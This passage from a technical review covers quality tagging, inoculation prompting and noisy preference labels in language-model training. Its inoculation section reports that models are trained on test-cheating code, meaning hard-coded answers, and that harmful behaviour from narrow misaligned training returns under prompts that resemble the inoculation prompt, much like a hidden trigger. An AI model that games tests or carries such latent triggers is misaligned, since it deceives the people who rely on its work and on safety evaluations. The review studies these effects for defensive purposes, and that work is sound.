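Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, applied quality tags to pretraining on about 100 billion tokens. (A later section covers their comparison of tags with filtering, along with an earlier pretraining study by Korbak and colleagues and an experiment with robots.) Their method, developed mainly at NVIDIA, has three steps:

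1. A judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, grades each document from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, density and accuracy of facts, and efficiency. It then gives an overall grade and a critique of one or two sentences.
2. The developer puts either the critique or a tag for the overall grade ("low", "medium-low", "medium", "medium-high" or "high") before the document and trains on the result as usual.
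3. In use, the developer puts a tag or a critique before the prompt.

They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch and tagged only two collections of mathematics and code, about 22% of the training text. The model averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for a model trained on the same text without tags. Most of the gain came from mathematics and code. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 35.8 to 50.2, but the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 58.1 to 56.1.

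The researchers included the judge in their compute figures, counting six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token the judge reads or writes. Training the 7.5-billion-parameter model therefore takes 45 billion operations per token. The judge uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, so it needs roughly 6 billion operations per token, or 13% of the training figure. Grading 15% of the documents would add about 2% to the compute for one training pass through all of them, plus the compute for reading the rubric and writing the critiques. With grading included, tagged training on mathematics or code needed up to 2.8 times less compute than plain training to reach the same score.

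The gains were less clear for models that had already had more training. Cui and colleagues took a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 18 trillion tokens and trained it further on mathematical text. Its GSM8K score fell from 92.1 to 78.3 with plain training, but only to 87.5 with tags. On code, tags raised the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 59.0 to 70.0, but lowered the score on MBPP, a similar test, from 59.6 to 55.3. In fine-tuning on three question-and-answer datasets, tags raised the average score by only 0.8 to 1.7 points over plain training. The researchers suggest that such data are already too uniform for quality grades to add much.

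Written critiques scored higher than tags, but this may be because the researchers had more prompts to choose from. In a run that continued from a partly trained model, the average was 46.8 with plain training, 53.1 with tags and 55.7 with critiques. The researchers had picked the critique by trying 50 of them on the benchmarks. When they picked from the same 50 for the plainly trained model, its average rose to 49.6, although it had never seen a critique in training. Compared with a baseline that had the same choice of prompts, critiques gained 6.1 points and tags 6.3.

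### Quality or format

If the tags convey quality, scores should rise from "low" to "high". The same run gives a mixed answer:

| Tag in use | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP, repaired | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, no tag | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 52.5 | 46.8 |
| Tagged training, no tag | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
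| Medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

The MBPP figures come from a repaired version of the test, which gives the model the first line of the function, including its name. In the original test, the "high" tag cut the score from 49.6 to 21.8 because the model chose more descriptive function names. A correct program failed if, for example, the test called find_Volume but the model had named the function calculate_triangular_prism_volume. This happened in 58% of the programs written with the "high" tag and 4% of those written without a tag.

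On the repaired test, every tag raises the score by at least seven points, and "low" does slightly better than "high", so the tags can't be helping there by conveying quality. They more likely help because only the mathematics and code collections had tags, so even a "low" tag signals that a document of that kind should follow. The grade clearly matters on GSM8K, where "high" scores 22.7 points more than "low", and "low" scores well below no tag.

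Even there, the grade may reflect style more than correctness. The rubric rewards step-by-step explanations, and a model that writes out its steps usually makes fewer arithmetic mistakes. Only one of the five criteria concerns accuracy, and it also rewards the number and obscurity of the facts. In one of the researchers' examples, a logic worksheet that the judge considered accurate got a 3 overall, partly because its material was elementary. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric suits code poorly and probably rewards conventional code. These results are therefore good evidence for tagging text by style and usefulness, but weak evidence about tagging wrong labels.

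Training another model with the same tags shuffled at random among the documents would separate the two explanations. Any remaining benefit would have to come from the presence of a tag, since the shuffled grades would contain no information. A developer could run this control on a small model before paying to grade a whole dataset.

### Learning which sources to trust

A tag can also change how much a model learns from a document, and this effect can last when no tag is present. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, demonstrated this with facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random aliases and wrote definitions such as "xyz Cleopatra", each with one of two tags in front. The tags were random strings, so they had no meaning before training. The experiment had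 three steps:

1. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions and on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did.
2. They trained it further on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but without any questions.
3. They asked untagged questions about the new aliases.

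The model answered better when the alias's definition had carried the reliable tag. Its training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so it had learned to reproduce them about equally well but relied more on the ones tagged reliable when answering.

The difference grew as the tags became more accurate. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them more than on the evidence, absorbing false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. This reliance makes systematic errors in reliability scores more harmful. If a judge regularly gives high grades to fluent but false documents, a model trained with those grades may absorb false claims from such documents more readily.

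The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Very large training batches almost eliminated it but also lowered accuracy in general. There is some evidence that training on a reliable definition pushes the model's parameters in a direction that also helps it answer related questions, but there is no complete explanation yet.

One result is hard to explain as simple trust in the reliable tag. When the researchers asked for the person's name directly, the model did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This ordering disappeared when they combined the two training stages. The effects were also small and the data artificial, so the experiment is a reason to record sources in training data, but it doesn't show how much this will help.

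### Inoculation prompting

Quality tags need both good and bad examples, but sometimes every example has the same flaw. If all the raters reward flattery, for instance, there are no frank answers to tag as "high". Inoculation prompting addresses this by requesting the flaw in the training prompts and leaving the request out when the model is used.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to one visible test. The training prompts asked for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. When later given ordinary prompts, the model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than one fine-tuned without these requests. With two of the four wordings, the model did better than it had before fine-tuning. It could still learn from the cheating programs how to follow instructions and write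 valid Python.

The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It needs a description of the flaw but no labels marking which examples have it. Adding the prompts to clean data did not significantly lower performance on the main tasks, though in one case the model became worse at following instructions.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" in training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They argue that the prompt makes the flaw less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose a model gives a flawed answer a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt and 90% under a prompt that requests the flaw. Training pushes that probability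 towards 100%, which is 99 percentage points away under the ordinary prompt but only 10 under the other, so the push towards the flaw is about a tenth as strong with the prompt that requests it.

This explanation suggests choosing the prompt by trying several on the model before training and taking the one that brings out the flaw most often. In four of five cases, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how often a prompt brought out the flaw before training and how well it worked. In the fifth, the initial model did not follow instructions and no prompt produced the flaw. The rule is also not fully reliable. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well for reducing flattery, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

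Part of the measured benefit may come simply from changing the prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that a model can tie everything it learns to a fixed training prompt, so good and bad behaviour both weaken when the prompt is removed. This probably explains some of the effect, since GPT-4.1 also learned to use capitals less well when the training prompt mentioned only Spanish. It can't explain all of it, because prompts unrelated to the flaw worked much worse in both 2025 studies. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, also report that wanted behaviour weakens when every example has the same prompt, and propose varying the prompts.

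A more serious problem is that the model can still show the flaw. Training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it harmful in many other situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models passed the standard tests, but prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt brought the harmful behaviour back, even when they had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs or on examples with written reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings the behaviour back more strongly if it produces internal activations close to those of the inoculation prompt.

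This problem can arise even without deliberate tags, because a model can treat any recognisable feature of the bad data as a tag. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. The resulting model gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 25% when asked to answer in the form of a Python string. Developers who use quality tags should therefore also test prompts that resemble the "low" tag or the low-quality data.

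Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a small set of extra parameters. They train these parameters to produce the flaw, keep them attached and unchanged while the model learns the main task, and then remove them. This worked in three cases where no prompt could produce the flaw. In one, the training answers were in enciphered French, and the model learned French without reliably picking up the unwanted cipher. The simplest version also left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. Averaged over nine tests, it suppressed the flaw more strongly but kept less of the wanted behaviour, though the margins of error were wide.

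Inoculation is most useful when a developer can name the flaw, such as flattery or cheating on tests. It does little against careless raters' random mistakes, since they share no pattern that a prompt could describe.

### Choosing and using tags

A developer should use the tag that works best on a trusted set of examples, which may not be the highest tag. When Cui and colleagues trained separate models on mathematics and on code, the best tag for each benchmark beat plain training by 8 to 11 points. Using the "high" tag throughout gave gains of 5.5 and 9.6 points on the two mathematics tests but only 0.4 and 0.7 on the two code tests. The gains of 8 to 11 points are somewhat optimistic because the best tags were picked on the same benchmarks used to measure them. A developer should choose the tag on one set of examples and measure its effect on another.

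The results on code were poor partly because only about 3.5% of the code documents had the top grade, and those tended to follow a narrow template. With the "high" tag, the model wrote longer programs and more often imported libraries that the test system didn't have. Hu and colleagues went further and asked for a score well above most of those in their training data. This relies on the model to extrapolate, so asking for a grade with plenty of examples is safer.

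A grade can also be common overall but missing for one kind of input, like the "careful" tag on dialect questions. Counting the examples for each combination of grade and topic before training reveals such gaps.

With fewer grades, each one contains more examples. Cui and colleagues always used five grades, so their results don't show which number is best. For one fine-tuning set, they had the judge compare documents in pairs, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, and set the grade boundaries by rank so that the top grade contained 15% of the documents. The average score rose from 45.4 to 46.1. Setting boundaries by rank guarantees enough examples in each grade, but the top grade in a poor dataset may still be poor.

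For labels, a developer can check the grades by comparing a sample from each with trusted answers. With 100 checked labels per grade and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. The developer can treat two grades as one if their measured accuracies differ by less than that, unless a larger sample shows a clear difference.

A model that has only seen tagged examples may behave unpredictably when the tag is missing. Cui and colleagues trained a model on code in which every document had a tag. When tested without a tag, it scored 40.1 on MBPP, compared with 49.6 for plain training, though it did slightly better than plain training on HumanEval. When only the mathematics and code collections had tags, the average score without a tag was the same as with plain training.

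Tag dropout, which hides the tag on a random share of training examples, prepares the model for this. In the running example, a model trained this way would learn 0.81 for an ordinary question without a tag and 0.95 for one with the tag "careful". *Knockout* hid image metadata half the time, but a lower rate may be enough for a model that will nearly always have a tag. The examples must be chosen at random, because if the tag is missing mainly from web pages, the model will learn that no tag means a web page.

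The developer's software, not the user, should add the tag. Cui and colleagues' tags are ordinary words in brackets, so anyone could type "low" in brackets and get worse answers. Removing such strings from users' messages prevents the simplest form of this misuse.

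## Preference data from annotators of uneven quality

A preference label depends on the annotator as well as on the two responses, but the standard Bradley–Terry model leaves the annotator out. It therefore can't distinguish a careless annotator from a pair of nearly equal responses. If developers recorded who gave each label, they can add the annotator to the model. Otherwise, they can drop or down-weight the pairs that look least reliable, or soften their labels.

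### A consistency parameter for each annotator

The simplest extension gives each annotator s a consistency c, which multiplies the difference between the two scores:

P(s prefers A to B) = σ(c · (r(A) − r(B))).

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes each annotator by a consistency, c, that ranges from −1 to 1. An annotator with c = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, one with c = 0 clicks at random, and one with c = −1 reverses every preference. When the scores of two responses differ by 2, an annotator picks the better response 88% of the time if c is 1, 73% if c is 0.5, and 55% if c is 0.1. If c is 0, the probability is 50% whatever the scores are, so the labels contain no information about the responses.

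The annotator's consistency, c, scales the log-odds of each preference, so each label's effect on the scores during training is also multiplied by c. For close pairs, the information in a label is proportional to c², so an annotator with a consistency of 0.5 has to judge four pairs to provide as much information as one judgement from an annotator with a consistency of 1. This is a form of conditioning on annotator quality, and the developer sets c to 1 when using the reward model.

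An older model, Crowd-BT, instead assumes that each annotator has a probability q of reporting the preference the ordinary model would produce, and otherwise reports the opposite. An annotator with q = 0.5 is clicking at random. The two models differ most on obvious pairs. If the scores are 6 apart, an annotator with a multiplier of c = 0.5 is right 95% of the time, while one with q = 0.8 is right only 80% of the time. Crowd-BT is therefore a better fit for people who sometimes click without reading, and the multiplier for people who read everything but can't see small differences.

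Comparisons alone can't separate scores from consistencies. Doubling every score and halving every consistency leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the developer has to fix a scale. Shejole and colleagues set the root-mean-square of the scores to 1. Reversing the sign of every score and every consistency also leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) discusses this ambiguity, which developers usually resolve by assuming that most annotators do better than chance.

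Fixing one overall scale for the scores does not determine each annotator's consistency if annotators have no items in common. Suppose Ana judges only poems and Ben judges only essays. If Ana prefers one poem to another 73% of the time, the scores may be 1 apart and her consistency 1, or 2 apart and her consistency 0.5. Ben's judgements of essays don't help distinguish these cases. Now suppose they both judge the same pair, and Ana picks the higher-scored item 88% of the time and Ben 73%. Her log-odds are 2 and his are 1, so she is twice as consistent. In a neural reward model, similar prompts can partly replace shared ones, but the estimates depend on how the model generalises.

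Estimating reliability from only a few labels requires a further assumption, or a handful of lucky answers will make an annotator look perfect. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) uses a prior that favours fairly high reliability and keeps estimates away from the extremes. It describes the result as a model's estimate of reliability, not a measurement of accuracy. Even with many labels, a single reliability score per annotator may be too crude. Liu and colleagues note that an annotator can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others, and they review models in which consistency varies with the type of prompt.

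On real data, the gains from modelling annotators have been small. Shejole and colleagues used 250,249 judgements by 4,091 workers about which of two faces was older. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and their version 79.2%. On 11,763 comparisons of how hard passages were to read, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, and Crowd-BT reached 70.0%. The creators of the face dataset had already removed workers who failed check questions, which left less to correct. When the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all annotators, the ordinary model became much less accurate, and the models with consistency parameters held up best. Consistency parameters therefore look most useful for limiting the harm from spammers that screening has missed.

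### Dropping difficult pairs

Another approach ignores who labeled each pair and removes pairs that are hard to learn. A pair may be hard because the responses are almost equally good, the reason for the preference is subtle, or the label is wrong.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, make the case for removing such pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, has three steps:

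1. Split the data in half at random, train a model with DPO on each half, and measure its loss on the pairs in the other half.
2. Do this for three different splits and average the three losses for each pair.
3. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss, and train on them from easiest to hardest.

Training on only the easiest half of the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rated the responses, raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a model based on Mistral 7B from 12.5% with plain DPO to 28.9%. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. After an adjustment for the judge's preference for long answers, the win rate rose from 15.1% to 27.1%. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as sorting them by difficulty, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

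Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. When they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in that dataset, performance still dropped, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main problem. But the test shows only that most of those labels were probably right. If 30% had been wrong, reversing them all would have left 70% wrong.

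In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree that difficult pairs do harm under DPO but argue that developers should use them differently. They call a pair difficult when the gap between its two responses' ratings is small, a measure that requires no extra computation. When they trained on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, results got worse as the gaps shrank.

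They favour the explanation that DPO rewards a larger difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, even if both are falling. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 5 and the rejected response's by 10. The difference grows by 5, so the loss falls, but the preferred response becomes about 150 times less likely. This can easily happen when the two responses are similar, because lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's.

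Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO on the easier pairs and then fine-tunes the model to imitate the preferred response in the 7,387 closest pairs, about 12% of UltraFeedback. These are the results for Llama-3-8B in both studies, as win rates in per cent:

| Test | Gao: plain DPO | Gao: Selective DPO | Pang: plain DPO | Pang: Selective DPO | Pang: MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 15.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 30.4 | 36.7 |
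| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 18.2 | 24.9 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 24.1 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 16.6 |

The two studies used different judge models, so scores can be compared only within each study. In Pang and colleagues' tests, Selective DPO improved only the win rate that was not adjusted for length, which suggests that much of its gain came from longer answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to produce longer answers. MixDPO did best on both versions of AlpacaEval 2 but did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard, which consists of harder prompts.

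In the fairest test of the disagreement, several models received the same DPO training on the easy pairs and differed only in how the difficult pairs were handled. Training on the difficult pairs by imitating the preferred responses gave a better length-adjusted win rate than discarding those pairs. But the result depends heavily on the threshold for calling a pair difficult. When Pang and colleagues treated about half the dataset as difficult, the length-adjusted win rate fell to 3.8%, well below plain DPO.

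Imitation also makes wrong labels less harmful, because copying the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses does little damage. But both responses can be bad, so a developer who tries this method should require a good rating as well as a small gap between the two.

Filtering by loss can also remove real disagreement between annotators. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, and a model has learned this probability correctly. Its loss is 0.51 on each label for A and 0.92 on each label for B, so dropping the 40 labels with the highest loss leaves only the labels for A. A model trained on the remaining labels then learns that A is far better, even though the annotators were split 60 to 40.

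### Label smoothing and noise correction

Instead of deciding which labels are wrong, a developer can change the DPO loss to allow for a known error rate. Let u be the DPO margin, the quantity inside the σ in the DPO loss, and let p = σ(u) be the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. The ordinary loss is −log σ(u). If a label is wrong with probability ε, one option is to average the losses under the two possible labels:

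label-smoothed loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(u) − ε · log σ(−u).

Eric Mitchell proposed this version, often called cDPO, in 2023. The alternative, rDPO, comes from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). It applies the correction for known error rates described in the section on weighting, which subtracts the loss on the opposite label instead of adding it:

rDPO loss = [−(1 − ε) · log σ(u) + ε · log σ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε).

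The difference is clearest in the gradients. Differentiating each loss with respect to u gives the strength of the push towards the recorded preference, with negative numbers meaning a push away from it. The table shows this push for ε = 0.2 when the model gives the truly better response a probability of 0.9.

| Loss | Push | Correct label (p = 0.9) | Flipped label (p = 0.1) | Probability of the better response after long training |
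|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 − p | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Label-smoothed DPO | 1 − ε − p | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| rDPO | (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) − p | 0.43 | 1.23 | 1.00 |

rDPO pushes hardest in the wrong direction on a flipped pair, but it works because it also pushes harder on the correct pairs, which are four times as common. Its average push towards the better response is 0.8 × 0.43 − 0.2 × 1.23 = 0.10, the same as plain DPO would give with clean labels. Label smoothing does less damage on each flipped pair, but its average push is −0.22, so it makes the model less confident than plain DPO does.

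The last column assumes that many similar pairs share one clear preference. If the model can memorise individual pairs, label smoothing has the advantage over rDPO, because it stops pushing once p reaches 0.8, even on a flipped pair. rDPO still pushes with a strength of 0.33 when p is 1, so a developer who uses it should train for few passes and watch for signs of memorisation.

Tests with artificial noise favour rDPO. *Provably Robust DPO* reports that rDPO maintained its performance with 40% of labels flipped, while plain DPO got worse. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, trained Llama-2-7B to summarise Reddit posts with 20% of the labels flipped and used GPT-5.1 to compare the results with those of plain DPO. The rDPO model won 45% of comparisons and lost 13%. The label-smoothing model won 14%, lost 36%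 and tied the rest. Label smoothing probably did worse partly because lower confidence in DPO also means a smaller change from the reference model, so a different β might remove part of the deficit.

Smoothing made little difference on the original UltraFeedback labels. When Gao and colleagues assumed that each label had a 60% chance of being right, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate changed from 12.5% to 12.7% for Mistral 7B and from 15.5% to 14.8% for Llama-3-8B.

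### Weighting pairs by agreement

One error rate for the whole dataset ignores differences between annotators. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use those differences in a method called reliability-guided preference optimization:

1. Run the Dawid–Skene algorithm on the votes, with three possible true answers: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. An annotator's reliability is the average of their estimated accuracies on the three.
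2. Drop the pairs that are most probably ties. For the rest, use the most probable winner as the label.
3. For each remaining pair, weight every vote for A or B by the annotator's reliability, and calculate the entropy H of the result. H is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split.
4. Multiply the pair's DPO loss by ½ · [1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ)], where λ is a constant.

With λ = 1, the weights range only from 0.50 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote, and a 3–2 vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51. The weights measure the annotators' agreement on a pair, not their reliability. If only one annotator chose a side and the pair survives step 2, the vote counts as unanimous, however unreliable that annotator is.

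Huang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs and identifies its 227 annotators. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify annotators, so the researchers used each annotation's position in the record, from first to sixth, instead. The estimated reliabilities of these positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, which suggests that the positions differ systematically. But if several people's labels share a position, the method can't single out the careless annotators. Even with identities, a very low score may not mean that an annotator was careless, because most of the MultiPref annotators with such scores had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

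For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on MultiPref, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.6% with plain DPO and 38.3% with the full method. Without the weights in steps 3 and 4 it was 37.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing labels and dropping ties. Without the reliability estimates it was 35.8%. The method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and so trained on about a fifth fewer pairs than plain DPO. Removing the same number of pairs at random would show how much of the gain depends on the reliability estimates. Dropping the pairs annotators said they were least confident about gave 36.1%.

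On HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 49.1% before any preference training, 44.3% after plain DPO and 46.4% after training with the method. Beating plain DPO on noisy data is not enough to justify the training if the original model scored higher.

### Weights learned without trusted labels

Qu and colleagues' own method, meta-reweighted DPO, needs neither annotator identities nor trusted labels. A small network sets each pair's weight from the model's current margin and the sum of the DPO rewards for the two responses. To train this network, they translate prompts into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but should preserve the meaning. They then adjust the weights so that the model's preferences stay the same under both wordings, using only pairs on which the model is at least 60% confident.

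Positive weights can correct for flipped labels if they depend on which response the label favours. Suppose 90% of people would prefer A, but random flips reduce A's share of the recorded labels to 74%. Giving labels for A 3.16 times the weight of labels for B restores the 90%. The difficulty is to find such weights without knowing the true share, and the method's success varied with the task and the number of flips:

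| Task | Labels flipped | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Flipped labels' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| Reddit summaries | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| Reddit summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| HH-RLHF dialogue | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| HH-RLHF dialogue | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF dialogue | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

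At 20% noise, the weights halved the influence of flipped labels on the summaries but reduced it by only a quarter on HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons between dialogue responses. At 40% noise on HH-RLHF, the weights barely distinguished flipped from unflipped labels. Part of the difference between the tasks may come from errors in the original labels, since an unflipped label could already have been wrong.

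The next table compares the trained models with plain DPO. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, on 800 prompts:

| Method | Summaries, 20% | 30% | 40% | HH-RLHF, 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-smoothed DPO | −22 | −24 | −15 | −21 | −21 | −9 |
| rDPO | +33 | +41 | +41 | +25 | +33 | +22 |
| Weight fixed at σ(u) | +44 | +53 | +37 | +45 | +49 | +20 |
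| Meta-reweighted DPO | +48 | +53 | +50 | +45 | +61 | +24 |

The method in the third row uses no extra network. It weights each pair by the probability the model currently gives to the recorded preference, and it nearly matches the learned weights in four of the six columns. A developer could reasonably start with this method and add the network only if a trial shows a clear benefit.

Both kinds of weight rely on the model's own predictions, so they can reinforce a mistake that most annotators share, as loss-based filters can. Rewording the prompt doesn't help, because a model that has learned to favour longer answers will favour them under both wordings.

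### Conditioning on the annotator

A consistency parameter assumes that everyone has the same tastes and differs only in how reliably they express them. An annotator-conditioned reward model drops that assumption by taking the annotator as an input. Liu and colleagues describe a version that can be written as

P(s prefers A to B) = σ(v · Θ · [φ(A) − φ(B)]),

where φ is the list of numbers with which a language model represents a prompt and response, v is a list of numbers that describes annotator s, and Θ is a table of learned coefficients. The list v can encode the annotator's identity or facts such as background and expertise. Identities allow for personal quirks but give no prediction for a new person. Background facts do, on the assumption that people with similar backgrounds judge alike.

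Fitting a separate set of coefficients for every annotator would need far too much data. With MultiPref's 227 annotators and 4,096 numbers per response, Θ would have 929,792 coefficients. Developers therefore restrict Θ to a few underlying patterns, such as a taste for detail or for caution, and give each annotator a weight for each pattern. Five patterns need only 21,615 coefficients. With a single pattern, the formula reduces to the consistency model, because each annotator has one weight that multiplies a shared score.

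Conditioning usually needs a record of who gave each label. If half the labels favour A over B, the annotators may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and the other half B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that anonymous pairwise choices can't in general reveal such groups, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

The same idea works without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes GDPO, a variant of DPO that first predicts how beliefs are distributed among people and then generates a response that matches a particular belief.

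A developer using a conditioned model has to decide whose judgement to request. The choice can change which response scores higher if annotators have different tastes, but it hardly matters if they differ only in consistency. In that case, requesting a more consistent annotator's judgement makes the score differences between responses larger but leaves their ranking the same, and doubling the scores has the same effect on reinforcement learning as halving the penalty for moving away from the initial model.

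Suppose three equally careful annotators give A an advantage over B of +1, +1 and −4. A majority prefers A. The average advantage is −0.67, which favours B. Averaging the three probabilities of preferring A gives 0.49, almost a tie. Liu and colleagues list several possible targets, including average, subgroup and personal preferences, and treat the choice among them as a central problem in its own right. (A later section considers what this choice does to minority preferences.)

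Experts may have tastes that ordinary users don't share, such as a liking for technical language, so requesting an expert's judgement from the model may not serve those users well. Experts may also have judged only certain subjects, in which case the model has to extrapolate their preferences to others, as with the dialect questions in the first section. A developer can compare the model's predictions for different annotators with a target set labelled by the people the system is meant to serve, and request the annotator or group that matches best.

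### How much noise there really is

Several of these methods need an estimate of the noise rate, and published estimates are easy to misread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives a figure of 39% for HH-RLHF, which is the share of examples (125,334 of 321,600) that the program Cleanlab flagged. Cleanlab uses confident learning, which also flagged many correct labels in the tests described earlier, so the figure doesn't show how many labels are wrong.

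Preference data pose an extra difficulty for such a program. The paper treats reward modelling as scoring one response at a time, but HH-RLHF annotators chose between two. They could correctly reject a good response because the alternative was better, or choose a bad one because the alternative was worse. If the program also evaluated responses one at a time, it would flag many of these correct labels.

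A low estimate doesn't prove that labels are good either. The same program flagged only 6% of UltraFeedback, where language models gave the ratings. A judge with a consistent bias produces labels that are easy to predict, so few of them look suspicious.

Mistaking the flagged share for the error rate could harm training. The paper's method, SelectiveRM, leaves out examples whose ratings conflict with those of similar responses, and it worked best when the share left out was close to the true noise rate. A developer who set that share to 39% for HH-RLHF would discard about 125,000 examples, many of which may be correct. An rDPO user who entered ε = 0.39 would divide the loss by 0.22 and greatly increase the variance. Having trusted annotators rejudge a few hundred randomly chosen pairs gives a better estimate of the error rate, if they can mark pairs as too close to call.

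Artificial flips also differ from real annotator errors. Real annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs, while random flips affect obvious pairs just as often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators pick the lower-scoring response 5% of the time when the scores differ by 3 and 40% of the time when they differ by 0.4. Flipping a fifth of the labels at random raises these rates to 23% and 44%. The flips therefore add most of their errors to obvious pairs, where errors are most harmful and easiest to detect.

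Random flips are also independent, so they cancel out over many similar pairs, while a shared preference for long or flattering answers does not. They don't depend on who gave the label either, so they can't be used to test whether a method identifies careless annotators. They resemble labels from people who click at random, so results such as rDPO's are good evidence for datasets with many such people.

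For other kinds of error, the tests on original labels are a better guide, and they show much smaller gains. Modelling annotators added 0.2 points on the face comparisons, and reversing the UltraFeedback labels that disagreed with a separate reward model raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by about half a point. A developer choosing between these methods should train each one on the dataset's original labels and test it on trusted judgements. If the comparison needs artificial noise, copying the mistakes of a real careless annotator, including which pairs they got wrong, is more informative than flipping labels at random.

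## Experiments that compare the three directly

Most of the results so far compare one method with plain training, which doesn't show how the methods would rank on the same data. Four studies have tested filtering, weighting and conditioning side by side, with the same or nearly the same quality scores. Conditioning did best overall in three of them, and the fourth had no consistent winner. Each study has a flaw that could explain part of its result.

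### Pretraining on web text and code

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters, small by current standards, on 3.32 billion tokens. The three separate goals were to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal information such as names and email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the language's style guide. For each goal, an automatic tool scored every sentence or line of code. The toxicity tool was a classifier that estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. The other two tools counted personal details or style violations per character.

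All the models had the same architecture and token budget, and the methods used the scores as follows:

- **Filtering** dropped documents whose average score was worse than a threshold and repeated the rest to fill the budget.
- **Weighting** multiplied the loss on each sentence or line by exp(score/β). A second version used advantages instead of raw scores.
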